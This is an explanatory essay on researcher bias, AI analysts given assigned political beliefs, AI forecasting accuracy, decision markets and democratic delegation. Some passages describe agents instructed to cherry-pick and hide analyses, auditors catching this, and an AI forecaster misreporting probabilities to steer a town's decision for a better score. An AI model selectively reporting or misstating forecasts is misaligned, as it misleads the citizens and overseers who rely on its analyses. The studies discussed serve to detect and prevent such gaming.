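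The original 2022 study concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau reply that the study compared teams that had made the same design choices. If supporters of immigration tend to measure flows, and flows tend to give higher estimates, then comparing only teams that measured flows would hide the effect of their politics, because their politics influenced the choice of measure. This objection to the method is sound, whatever the size of the gap.

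Other researchers in the experiment also rated descriptions of the models without knowing who had proposed them or what results they had produced. Models from moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.03 above for anti-immigration teams and 0.33 below for pro-immigration teams. The raters may simply have preferred conventional designs, and Borjas and Breznau accept that an unusual design could be closer to the truth.

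### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the gap depends on a coding error. They argue that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradicted the claim of bias. After they corrected the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

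Adjusting for discipline can remove a team's influence on a result without anyone deleting the team. In an invented example, a pro-immigration team of sociologists gets +0.04, an anti-immigration team of sociologists gets −0.04, and an anti-immigration team of economists gets +0.10. The two anti-immigration teams average +0.03, so the unadjusted gap is only 0.01. After the adjustment, teams are compared only within their own discipline. The economists have no other economists to be compared with, so they no longer affect the result, and the gap rises to 0.08. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of the four disputed teams was likewise the only one in its category.

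Auspurg and Brüderl also object to a pattern called suppression, in which an association is close to zero until the researcher adds controls. They regard it as a warning sign unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it, and they find no such reason in the paper. They tried 84 models, and the effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that they see no reason to correct their conclusions. They had acknowledged from the start that the sample was small and that the experiment was not designed to test for bias. A preprint of the reply (Breznau and Borjas 2026) adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have published rechecks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which might indicate a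 bias of their own. But people who recheck studies may well choose ones that already look doubtful, and the accusation is irrelevant to how four teams should be coded.

The dispute is a case of analytic flexibility. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a 10% significance level. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of their 84 models. Both counts can be correct because each side chose which models to include. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his blog post *The new rule in economics* (2026), notes that a table in the reply gives a star, the usual sign of significance, to results at the 20% level. He would prefer the two authors to say openly that their data are noisy.

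The estimates lean in the direction that Borjas and Breznau expected, but whether the lean is statistically significant can depend on four of the 71 teams. The researchers' politics may have affected their results a little, a lot or not at all. More teams would help, but few academics say they want tougher immigration laws, and some who want them may have kept that to themselves.

### AI analysts with assigned beliefs

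AI lets researchers repeat this kind of experiment many times and choose the analysts' beliefs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same immigration data and question. In a short paragraph, the researchers told one group of agents that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and told another group that they were scientists who wanted much more relaxed ones. The researchers instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none of them to reach a particular result.

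The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each one fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Twenty agents worked under each belief. The researchers repeated the experiment with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or two percentage points of support for each point of immigration. Miao and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.028 among human teams and conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The other three questions and a rerun of the immigration question with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced gaps in the expected direction.

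The 72% figure should be read with caution because Miao and colleagues labeled human teams anti- or pro-immigration by whether the teams expected immigration to reduce support for welfare. That expectation was almost uncorrelated with views on immigration policy. The classification also explains why their gap between the two groups of human teams differs from Borjas and Breznau's 0.085. Miao and colleagues attribute 516 human estimates to anti-immigration teams, whereas Borjas and Breznau attribute only 134. Borjas and Breznau also found that a team's expectation had no significant effect on its estimates once they controlled for its politics and training.

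The agents' instructions also mixed values with factual beliefs. The pro-immigration paragraph contained a policy preference, that immigration laws should be relaxed, and a factual belief, that the evidence generally suggests immigration doesn't undermine support for welfare. The second is an answer to the question the agents had to study. The gap could therefore come from the preference, the belief or both. A cleaner test of whether values affect estimates would give agents only the preference.

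Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that the figures no longer had any systematic connection with people's attitudes. The two groups of agents still disagreed by 0.008, two fifths of the gap on the real data. This remaining gap must come from how the agents searched and which results they chose to report.

Because the agents recorded every model, the researchers could see how the disagreement developed. In the first round the two groups got nearly the same results. The gap grew over the next nine rounds and again when the agents picked their main findings. The pro-immigration agents used flow measures more often and stock measures less often than the anti-immigration agents. Flow measures tended to give positive results and stock measures negative ones.

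The agents also interpreted the same result differently. When a simple model showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent thought differences between countries were probably distorting it and planned to adjust for them. Both reactions are reasonable. Models that included the adjustment were somewhat more likely to give negative results, so it didn't favour the pro-immigration side.

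### Why reviewers didn't catch it

A different AI model reviewed the 160 main findings from all four questions and passed 137 of them, or 86%. It failed an analysis only if it found an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Analyses on the two sides of each question passed at similar rates. People with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses. Three people judged each one, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

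These rates show that opposite conclusions can both look respectable, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers didn't agree closely with one another either.

Even perfect reviewers would have missed the main problem, which was that an agent could try 100 models and report the most convenient one. They saw only a summary of the chosen model, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had planned it from the start. In the speed limit example, a resident who reads that deaths fell by a quarter in the neighbouring town can check the arithmetic, but can't tell how many other comparisons the analyst tried.

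Searching with AI is also quick and cheap. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A campaign group could run dozens of honest-looking analyses of the speed limit in an afternoon and publish the one it liked best.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this problem, which they call the m-value, short for multiverse value. It measures how unusual a reported result is among all the results that acceptable analyses of the same data would give. The more familiar p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance in the data would produce such an extreme result. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t, it is

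m(t) = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result of t or lower, share with a result of t or higher)

Doubling the smaller share treats unusually high and unusually low results alike. Suppose a report claims the lower speed limit would avert 9 deaths, and 4 out of 200 acceptable analyses give 9 or more. The m-value is 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. If reports were picked at random from the acceptable analyses, only 4% would have an m-value that low.

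To estimate m-values for the immigration question, the researchers pooled the models from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions. After review, 4,392 models remained, and 71% of their estimates were negative. The middle 95% of all the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average model's 95% confidence interval. The choice of analysis therefore created more uncertainty than chance in the data did, but a single study's confidence interval shows only the uncertainty from chance.

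Miao and colleagues then compared 897 results from human teams with this distribution. If the human results had been random picks from the agents' analyses, 5% of them would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%. One team reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test, but its m-value was 0.03.

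A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong. If most analysts make the same mistake, an analyst who avoids it will get an unusual answer. People also have to decide which analyses belong in the comparison. Miao and colleagues used equal numbers of agents with each kind of instruction, and a different mix would have given different m-values. The figures hardly changed when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but that test wouldn't detect a bias that both models share.

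The range of results may be more useful to citizens than the m-value. Suppose the AI reports that the middle 95% of acceptable analyses put the lives saved by the lower speed limit between 3 and 9. The break-even point is then between about 111,000 and 333,000 hours per death averted. As with the range of probabilities for the town's well, this range is as useful as an exact figure to Ann and Bob, whose weights of 100,000 and 500,000 hours lie outside it. A resident with a weight of 200,000 hours would still need to know which analysis is best. Building the comparison for the immigration question cost about $100, so a town could afford one for every important forecast.

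### Expecting a result and being told to find it

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that beliefs alone had much less effect. They gave agents three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. They specified in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate. Four AI models carried out 4,946 runs under five sets of instructions:

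- A neutral version asked for a rigorous analysis.
- A sceptical version added that the hypothesis was probably false.
- A confident version added that it was true.
- A confirmation-seeking version told the agent to search widely for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis.
- The strongest version told the agent to maximise the evidence by any means and to keep quiet about this in its report.

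Agents' expectations about whether the hypothesis was true had only a modest effect on how often they concluded that the data supported it, while instructions to look for support had a large effect. The share of agents that reported support was 34 percentage points higher with the strongest instructions than with the sceptical ones on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question.

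The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Miao and colleagues' agents also hardly differed in their first round, and their disagreement grew as they kept searching. They were told to recall their perspective at the start of every round, and they had to choose one of 100 models at the end. Belief probably matters more when an analyst has many results to choose from and is repeatedly reminded which side it is on. Bertran and colleagues also narrowed their agents' choices by fixing the quantity in advance. But that can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues did the same.

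Bertran and colleagues also had a better way to catch selective analysis, an AI auditor that read the full record of each run, including the code and all intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the neutral, sceptical and confident instructions, but 53% and 57% under the two that demanded support. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the differences between instructions but did not remove them. Some models also went along more readily than others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the auditor rejected 5% of neutral runs and 48% of runs under the strongest instructions.

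Deciding more of the analysis in advance may also help. In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the referees, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. A town could also publish its method before anyone looks at the data, but someone would still have to choose it.

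### Agents that nobody has steered

These experiments show that people can steer AI analysts with explicit orders and sometimes with a paragraph of background. A town asking an AI about a speed limit would normally give it neither, and would want to know whether the AI already leans one way without them. The experiments provide much less evidence about that.

Miao and colleagues ran some agents with a neutral instruction, but they pooled those agents' models with the others and published no separate average for them. Bertran and colleagues' neutral agents often contradicted one another when they analysed the same data. A town can reduce this variation by running many agents and looking at the whole range of results, but averaging the results would not remove a bias that all the agents share.

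Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of model matters. Under identical instructions, the four models in Bertran and colleagues' experiment differed substantially in how often they supported the hypotheses about referees and programming. These differences may come from the models' usual statistical choices and have nothing to do with politics, but they would still affect the estimates a town gets if it relies on one AI. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the differences may have changed.

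Researchers could test for a lean directly by giving neutral agents from several developers many shuffled versions of a politically sensitive dataset. Shuffling removes any real effect, so an unbiased agent's reported results should average close to zero. If one developer's agents kept finding that immigration, gun control, or a higher minimum wage did harm, the bias would come from the agents. Researchers could detect this without knowing the policy's true effect. Scoring an AI's forecasts against events could also expose a lean, but only for policies that governments adopt.

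The people who set up or use an AI can give it a lean even if it has none of its own. Miao and colleagues put the assigned beliefs in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and that users often can't see. The resulting reports would have looked like ordinary analysis. Users can also steer an AI by accident. Bertran and colleagues say that describing a hypothesis as plausible is similar to their confident instructions, which had a small effect, and that repeatedly asking for supporting evidence is similar to their confirmation-seeking instructions. They recommend that anyone who publishes an AI's analysis also publish the exact prompts, as researchers already do with code and data. For a town, that would mean publishing the operator's standing instructions as well as the council's questions.

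## Which predictions can show that an AI knows better

Publishing an AI's instructions lets people see how someone steered it. Scoring its forecasts lets them see how accurate it was, whoever did the steering. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. The forecaster states a probability f, the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

(f − o)²

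A lower score is better. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.8 that at least one person will die on the town's roads next year. If someone dies, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If nobody does, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better to say 0.5 every time.

Lu (2025) explains in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or playing safe. If the AI thinks the probability is 0.8, it can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by reporting 0.8, and a worse 0.2 by reporting either 1 or 0.6.

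To use such a record, residents need to know only that the AI published its forecasts before the events and how other forecasters did on the same questions. The AI's reasoning may be a poor guide to its accuracy anyway. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that human experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly.

A forecasting record can still mislead. Anyone can score well by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, so a score means little unless it is compared with others' scores on equally hard questions. Luck also matters when there are few questions. Lu cites a calculation that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament. A single town has too few road deaths to test any forecaster, so its residents would have to rely mostly on records from elsewhere.

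Tests on past events are less trustworthy than live ones, because the AI may come across the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, mentions that search engines sometimes put the wrong date on an article. A search limited to articles published before the end of June could then give the model a report from July.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench is a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. It puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. A program uses databases to write half of the questions, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over the next few months than there were on average in the past year. Prediction markets and forecasting websites supply the other half, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given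 date.

The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the exceptionally accurate people in his research. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 they were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who wrote the paper, expected the models to catch up in about November 2026.

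It happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The others, from xAI and Google DeepMind, had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which make a real human lead more plausible.

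Harford gives the scores as of October, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that then happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

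The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in mid-October that it was still gathering human forecasts.

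Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. If the new round uses the same method, it will update the human scores without testing people at their best.

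The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In the table, a score of 0 would be a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
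|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The professionals' lead had a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that they were better forecasters. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bot also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

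In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind partly because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

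The best AI forecasters are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions like these, and clearly more accurate than ordinary people. A town that used a general-purpose chatbot would get less accurate forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Whether the models copy the markets

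ForecastBench's main contest showed models the current market price for each market question, which amounts to the traders' estimate of the probability. Bastani and colleagues found in their own results that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the top model on those questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Bastani and colleagues say this shortcut works because markets are accurate, but shows little about a model's own ability. They kept a separate ranking for models that were given neither market prices nor tools. In the main contest, where models can look up prices themselves, the institute measures every forecast against the market price on the day the forecast is due, so that no forecaster can rank above the market without beating it.

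In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) checked how many entries had beaten the market price they were shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price. With so many entries, a few would beat the price by luck, and after allowing for this, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. Tested by themselves, both were ahead of the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers that test fair because other people had singled out those two before the analysis began.

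Cassi's system deliberately uses market prices. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how the system makes its own forecast, compares it with the market, and has a language model reconsider if the two are far apart. This improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market on American interest rate decisions. The AI's explanation of one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

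A careful human forecaster would look at the market too. But nobody runs a prediction market on a town's speed limit, so an AI that is good only at reading prices would not help the town. On market questions, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Those models had no access to news, so they don't represent the specialised systems well.

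The questions from databases are better evidence for the town, because most of them have no market price for an AI to copy. By July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in ForecastBench's preliminary results. Road deaths are also a regular statistic with a long history. If an AI has a good record on such series, the town can probably place some trust in its forecast of next year's deaths under the present limit.

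### Whether there is a ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that much of what happens is due to chance and that the best people already predict about as well as possible.

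Suppose the evidence available today leaves each of 100 events with a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who uses that evidence perfectly predicts 0.7 every time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. More intelligence would not lower that expected score without new evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan claim that trained people are already close to such a limit.

So far the prediction has held. The Forecasting Research Institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Metaculus's bots closed nearly the whole gap between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the small gain since then isn't statistically significant. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would continued progress measured by two noisy tournaments. De Neufville thinks the systems have room to improve because some of their faults look easy to fix, such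 as failing to read web pages that people can read. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The division of labour between AI and citizens doesn't depend on how this argument is settled. A town of 50,000 could hardly hire superforecasters for every decision, since a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander got a researched forecast from an AI in five minutes for $8. Even if that forecast is only as good as the best people's, it is still better than anything the council would otherwise have.

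### Which policy questions anyone can score

The questions in these tournaments resolve quickly. Lu's questions resolved after an average of 38 days, and Metaculus's spring questions within about five months. Citizens choosing a policy also need answers to other kinds of questions, many of which are much harder to check.

| Kind of question | Example | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run event | How many people will die on the town's roads next year? | The forecast itself, after a year |
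| Effect of a policy the town adopts | How many deaths does the lower limit avert? | Deaths under the lower limit, but not what they would have been under the old one |
| Effect of a policy the town rejects | How many deaths would the lower limit have averted? | Deaths under the old limit only |
| Effect over decades | How will the lower limit change where people live by 2060? | Nothing until long after the decision |
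| Unprecedented event | How many people will die on the roads once no human drives? | The outcome, but no record on similar events beforehand |

Suppose the AI predicts 15 deaths under the lower limit and 20 under the old one. If the town lowers the limit and 15 people die, residents have confirmed only the first prediction. The claim that the lower limit prevented 5 deaths also depends on the prediction of 20.

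Agreement between forecasters is only weak evidence that a prediction about effects over decades is right. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they may have read the same sources and made the same mistake. Scoring the predictions in 2040 would be of little use, because developers will have replaced both systems many times by then.

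Forecasters with good records can fail to predict unprecedented events, as progress in AI shows. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) before the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.

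### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still give the wrong idea of what a policy does. In Alexander's example, forecasters say in 2025 that the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. They may be right only because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and then last into 2027, even if voting for the Democrats does no harm.

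Speed limits could work the same way. Suppose a new motorway exit has an even chance of filling the town with traffic, and the council is much more likely to lower the limit if that happens.

| | Chance that the council lowers the limit | Deaths in ten years, old limit | Deaths in ten years, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 80% | 30 | 24 |
| Light traffic | 20% | 12 | 10 |

The lower limit saves lives either way, 6 in heavy traffic and 2 in light traffic. But if we learn only that the council lowered the limit, there is an 80% chance that traffic is heavy, and we should expect 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 10 = 21.2 deaths. If we learn that it kept the old limit, traffic is probably light, and we should expect 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 12 = 15.6. An AI that reported these two figures would have made two good conditional forecasts, but residents who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude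 that the lower limit kills about 6 people.

Scoring the forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both are right about the cases in which they apply. The town instead needs to know what would happen if the council set the limit regardless of traffic. One way to estimate this is to forecast each row separately and average the effects, which gives 4 deaths averted. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar suggestion to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no background conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI could forecast them all with little computation. The method works only if the AI includes the conditions that matter, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it does.

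Alexander reports that the institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new test.

Researchers are also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe that decision's effect directly. The real world is harder to predict than a game. But if a model forecasts events in Freeciv well and the effects of decisions there poorly, its record on real events would be weak evidence that it can forecast the effects of real policies.

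Randomised experiments come closer to policy. If 40 towns agree to take part and a lottery decides which 20 lower their speed limits, heavy traffic can't be why those towns were chosen. The difference in deaths between the two groups is then a fair estimate of the effect, and people can compare it with the AI's prediction.

Researchers have already scored AI on how well it predicts the results of simpler experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. They were just as accurate for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. This is impressive for a model now several generations old. But the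 experiments mostly measured how people answered questions after reading a short text, which is much easier to predict than how drivers will behave over ten years.

### When forecasts decide what gets tested

Scoring forecasts creates another problem when a town acts on them. Researchers found this problem in decision markets, where people bet on the results of each option and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some of these markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win.

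Suppose the town wants a year without road deaths and will adopt whichever speed limit has the higher forecast chance of one. The AI knows that the chance is 0.6 under the lower limit and 0.1 under the old one, and the town scores only the forecast for the limit it adopts. If the AI is honest, the town lowers the limit and the AI can expect a Brier score of 0.24, where lower scores are better. If it reports 0.05 for the lower limit instead of 0.6, the town keeps the old limit, which is worse for road safety but makes the outcome easier to predict, and the AI can expect a score of 0.09. The false forecast is never scored, because the town never tries the lower limit.

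Chen and colleagues found a remedy, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) sets out. The organiser draws lots, gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the town gives the limit with the better forecast a 90% chance and the other 10%. An honest AI can now expect

0.9 × 0.24/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09/0.1 = 0.33

With the false forecast, the AI's expected score for the lower limit rises to about 0.54, and its total to about 0.63. The chances cancel out, so the AI gains nothing by influencing which limit the town picks, and an honest forecast again gets the best score. No scoring rule can guarantee this in general unless every option has some chance of being picked.

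*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the guarantee requires the town to sometimes adopt the policy it expects to be worse. The town can make this rare, but if an option has only a 1% chance of being chosen, its score has to count 100 times, and the total then depends mostly on luck. The paper proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy instead, so that the town can always take the option that looks best.

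An AI doesn't bet for money, but a developer who trained it on its forecasting results for adopted policies would still reward the same false forecasts, even unintentionally. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) warns of the same problem when forecasts directly determine the choice. The risk is smaller if the AI's training is unrelated to the decisions it advises on, which is a reason to train and score it mainly on questions whose outcome becomes known whatever the town does.

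An even lottery would also solve the motorway problem, because traffic would be equally likely to be heavy under either limit. The expected deaths would be 17 under the lower limit and 21 under the old one, and the difference of 4 is the true average effect. Few councils would settle a permanent law by lottery, but they might accept one for a one-year trial or for deciding which streets get the lower limit first.

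### From scored questions to unscored ones

Most of the predictions the town's residents want will never be scored, so they have to decide how far to trust an AI because of its good record on other questions. That record gives them some reason to trust it, because forecasting well on hundreds of varied questions takes general skills, such as finding relevant data and working out how often similar things have happened before. Those skills also give the AI an advantage on a ten-year question, even if nobody can measure how large it is.

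In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argued that technocrats underestimate how hard it is to predict people's behaviour. This matters especially for policy, because a policy's effects depend on how people respond to it. Their responses depend on their ideas, which vary from person to person and are hard for outsiders to know. One driver may obey a lower speed limit because she thinks it is fair, another may ignore it because he thinks the police won't enforce it, and a third may start driving through side streets past a school. Past behaviour is an uncertain guide to how people will respond, because their ideas change.

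Tournament results are a partial answer to Friedman. Many of the questions are about what people will do, and the best forecasters do much better than chance on them. But much of that success may come from expecting things to stay as they are. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for short-term questions, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of a policy, since policies are meant to change what people do.

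A good average can also hide weak areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. A town should therefore ask for the AI's record on traffic and local government separately from its record on elections and share prices.

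Even people who trust AI forecasters stop trusting them on some questions. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside the range of things they were good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they really challenged his views. He may have been right, since such a treaty would be unprecedented. But residents who dislike a forecast about the speed limit could make the same objection, and it would be harder to answer if nobody had agreed beforehand on which questions the AI's track record covers.

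Before it asks for a forecast, the town could list the questions closest to its own and have the AI answer them, such as how many people will die next year in each of 40 towns that have just changed their limits. A good record on those questions would support the AI's forecast of deaths under the lower limit. If some of those towns had set their limits by drawing lots, it would also support the estimate of deaths averted. Neither result would give residents much reason to trust a forecast of where people will live in 2060.

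## What is left to citizens: choosing aims and weights

No matter how much residents trust the AI's forecasts, they still have to decide what they want clearly enough for someone else to act on it. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has worked out this job in the most detail, though with human experts in mind. Plato criticised democracy as incompatible with a division of labour between people who know and people who don't. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) describes his attempts to combine the two. He wanted citizens to have a role that left them in charge and that they could fill alongside their jobs and families.

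He answers that citizens choose society's aims and the constraints that nobody may break in pursuing them, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to pursue those aims. Because aims conflict, citizens also need "trade-off schedules", which set how much of one aim to give up for another. In the town, "fewer road deaths" would be an aim, 200,000 hours of travel per death averted would be an entry in a trade-off schedule, and "no cameras that photograph every driver" would be a constraint.

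Christiano allows that some people may be wiser about aims than others. Ann may think that her neighbour understands justice better than she does, and may take his advice. But there is no public standard for ranking people's moral knowledge, so any official ranking would seem to many residents to favour the interests of those ranked highest. Christiano therefore gives everyone an equal vote and lets each person decide whom to listen to.

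In *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, Prijić-Samaržija (2015) lists two other jobs that Christiano gives to citizens. They judge how well others have pursued citizens' aims, and their differing interests lead to different lines of research. If nobody in the town complained about traffic noise, for example, experts would have little reason to study it.

### What keeps the experts honest

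An engineer who dislikes the town's aims could mislead the residents, and few of them would notice. To prevent this, Christiano relies on solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions.

Suppose the town's cycling association employs a traffic engineer. She cycles to work and wants what the members want, so they have some reason to trust her (solidarity). A physics teacher in the association couldn't build her traffic model but can follow enough of it to notice a bad step (overlapping understanding). The drivers' association has its own engineer, who looks for evidence that she ignored (competition). If she makes serious mistakes or twists her results, she may lose her reputation and her job (sanctions).

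These mechanisms work less well for an AI. It doesn't share a background with cyclists or drivers. It can explain a forecast to a physics teacher, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number. The town can make several AIs compete, though they may have learned the same mistakes from the same data. Public scores partly substitute for competition and sanctions, since a developer whose AI forecasts badly will lose customers, but only for questions whose answers eventually become known.

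### Brennan's objections

Jason Brennan defends rule by the well-informed. In *Values-Only Voting?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who picks the destination while the captain does the sailing. Even an owner who can't sail is in charge, because he can fire the captain. But the owner can tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, and Brennan thinks voters often can't tell whether the government has achieved the aims they chose.

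Brennan imagines that voters elect a Full Employment Party, whose only goal is to reduce unemployment. Four years later, unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible economy. Voters would need to know a lot of social science to tell which, and Christiano's proposal assumes they don't. They could ask experts, but Brennan replies that voters who could choose well between experts would hardly need the proposal.

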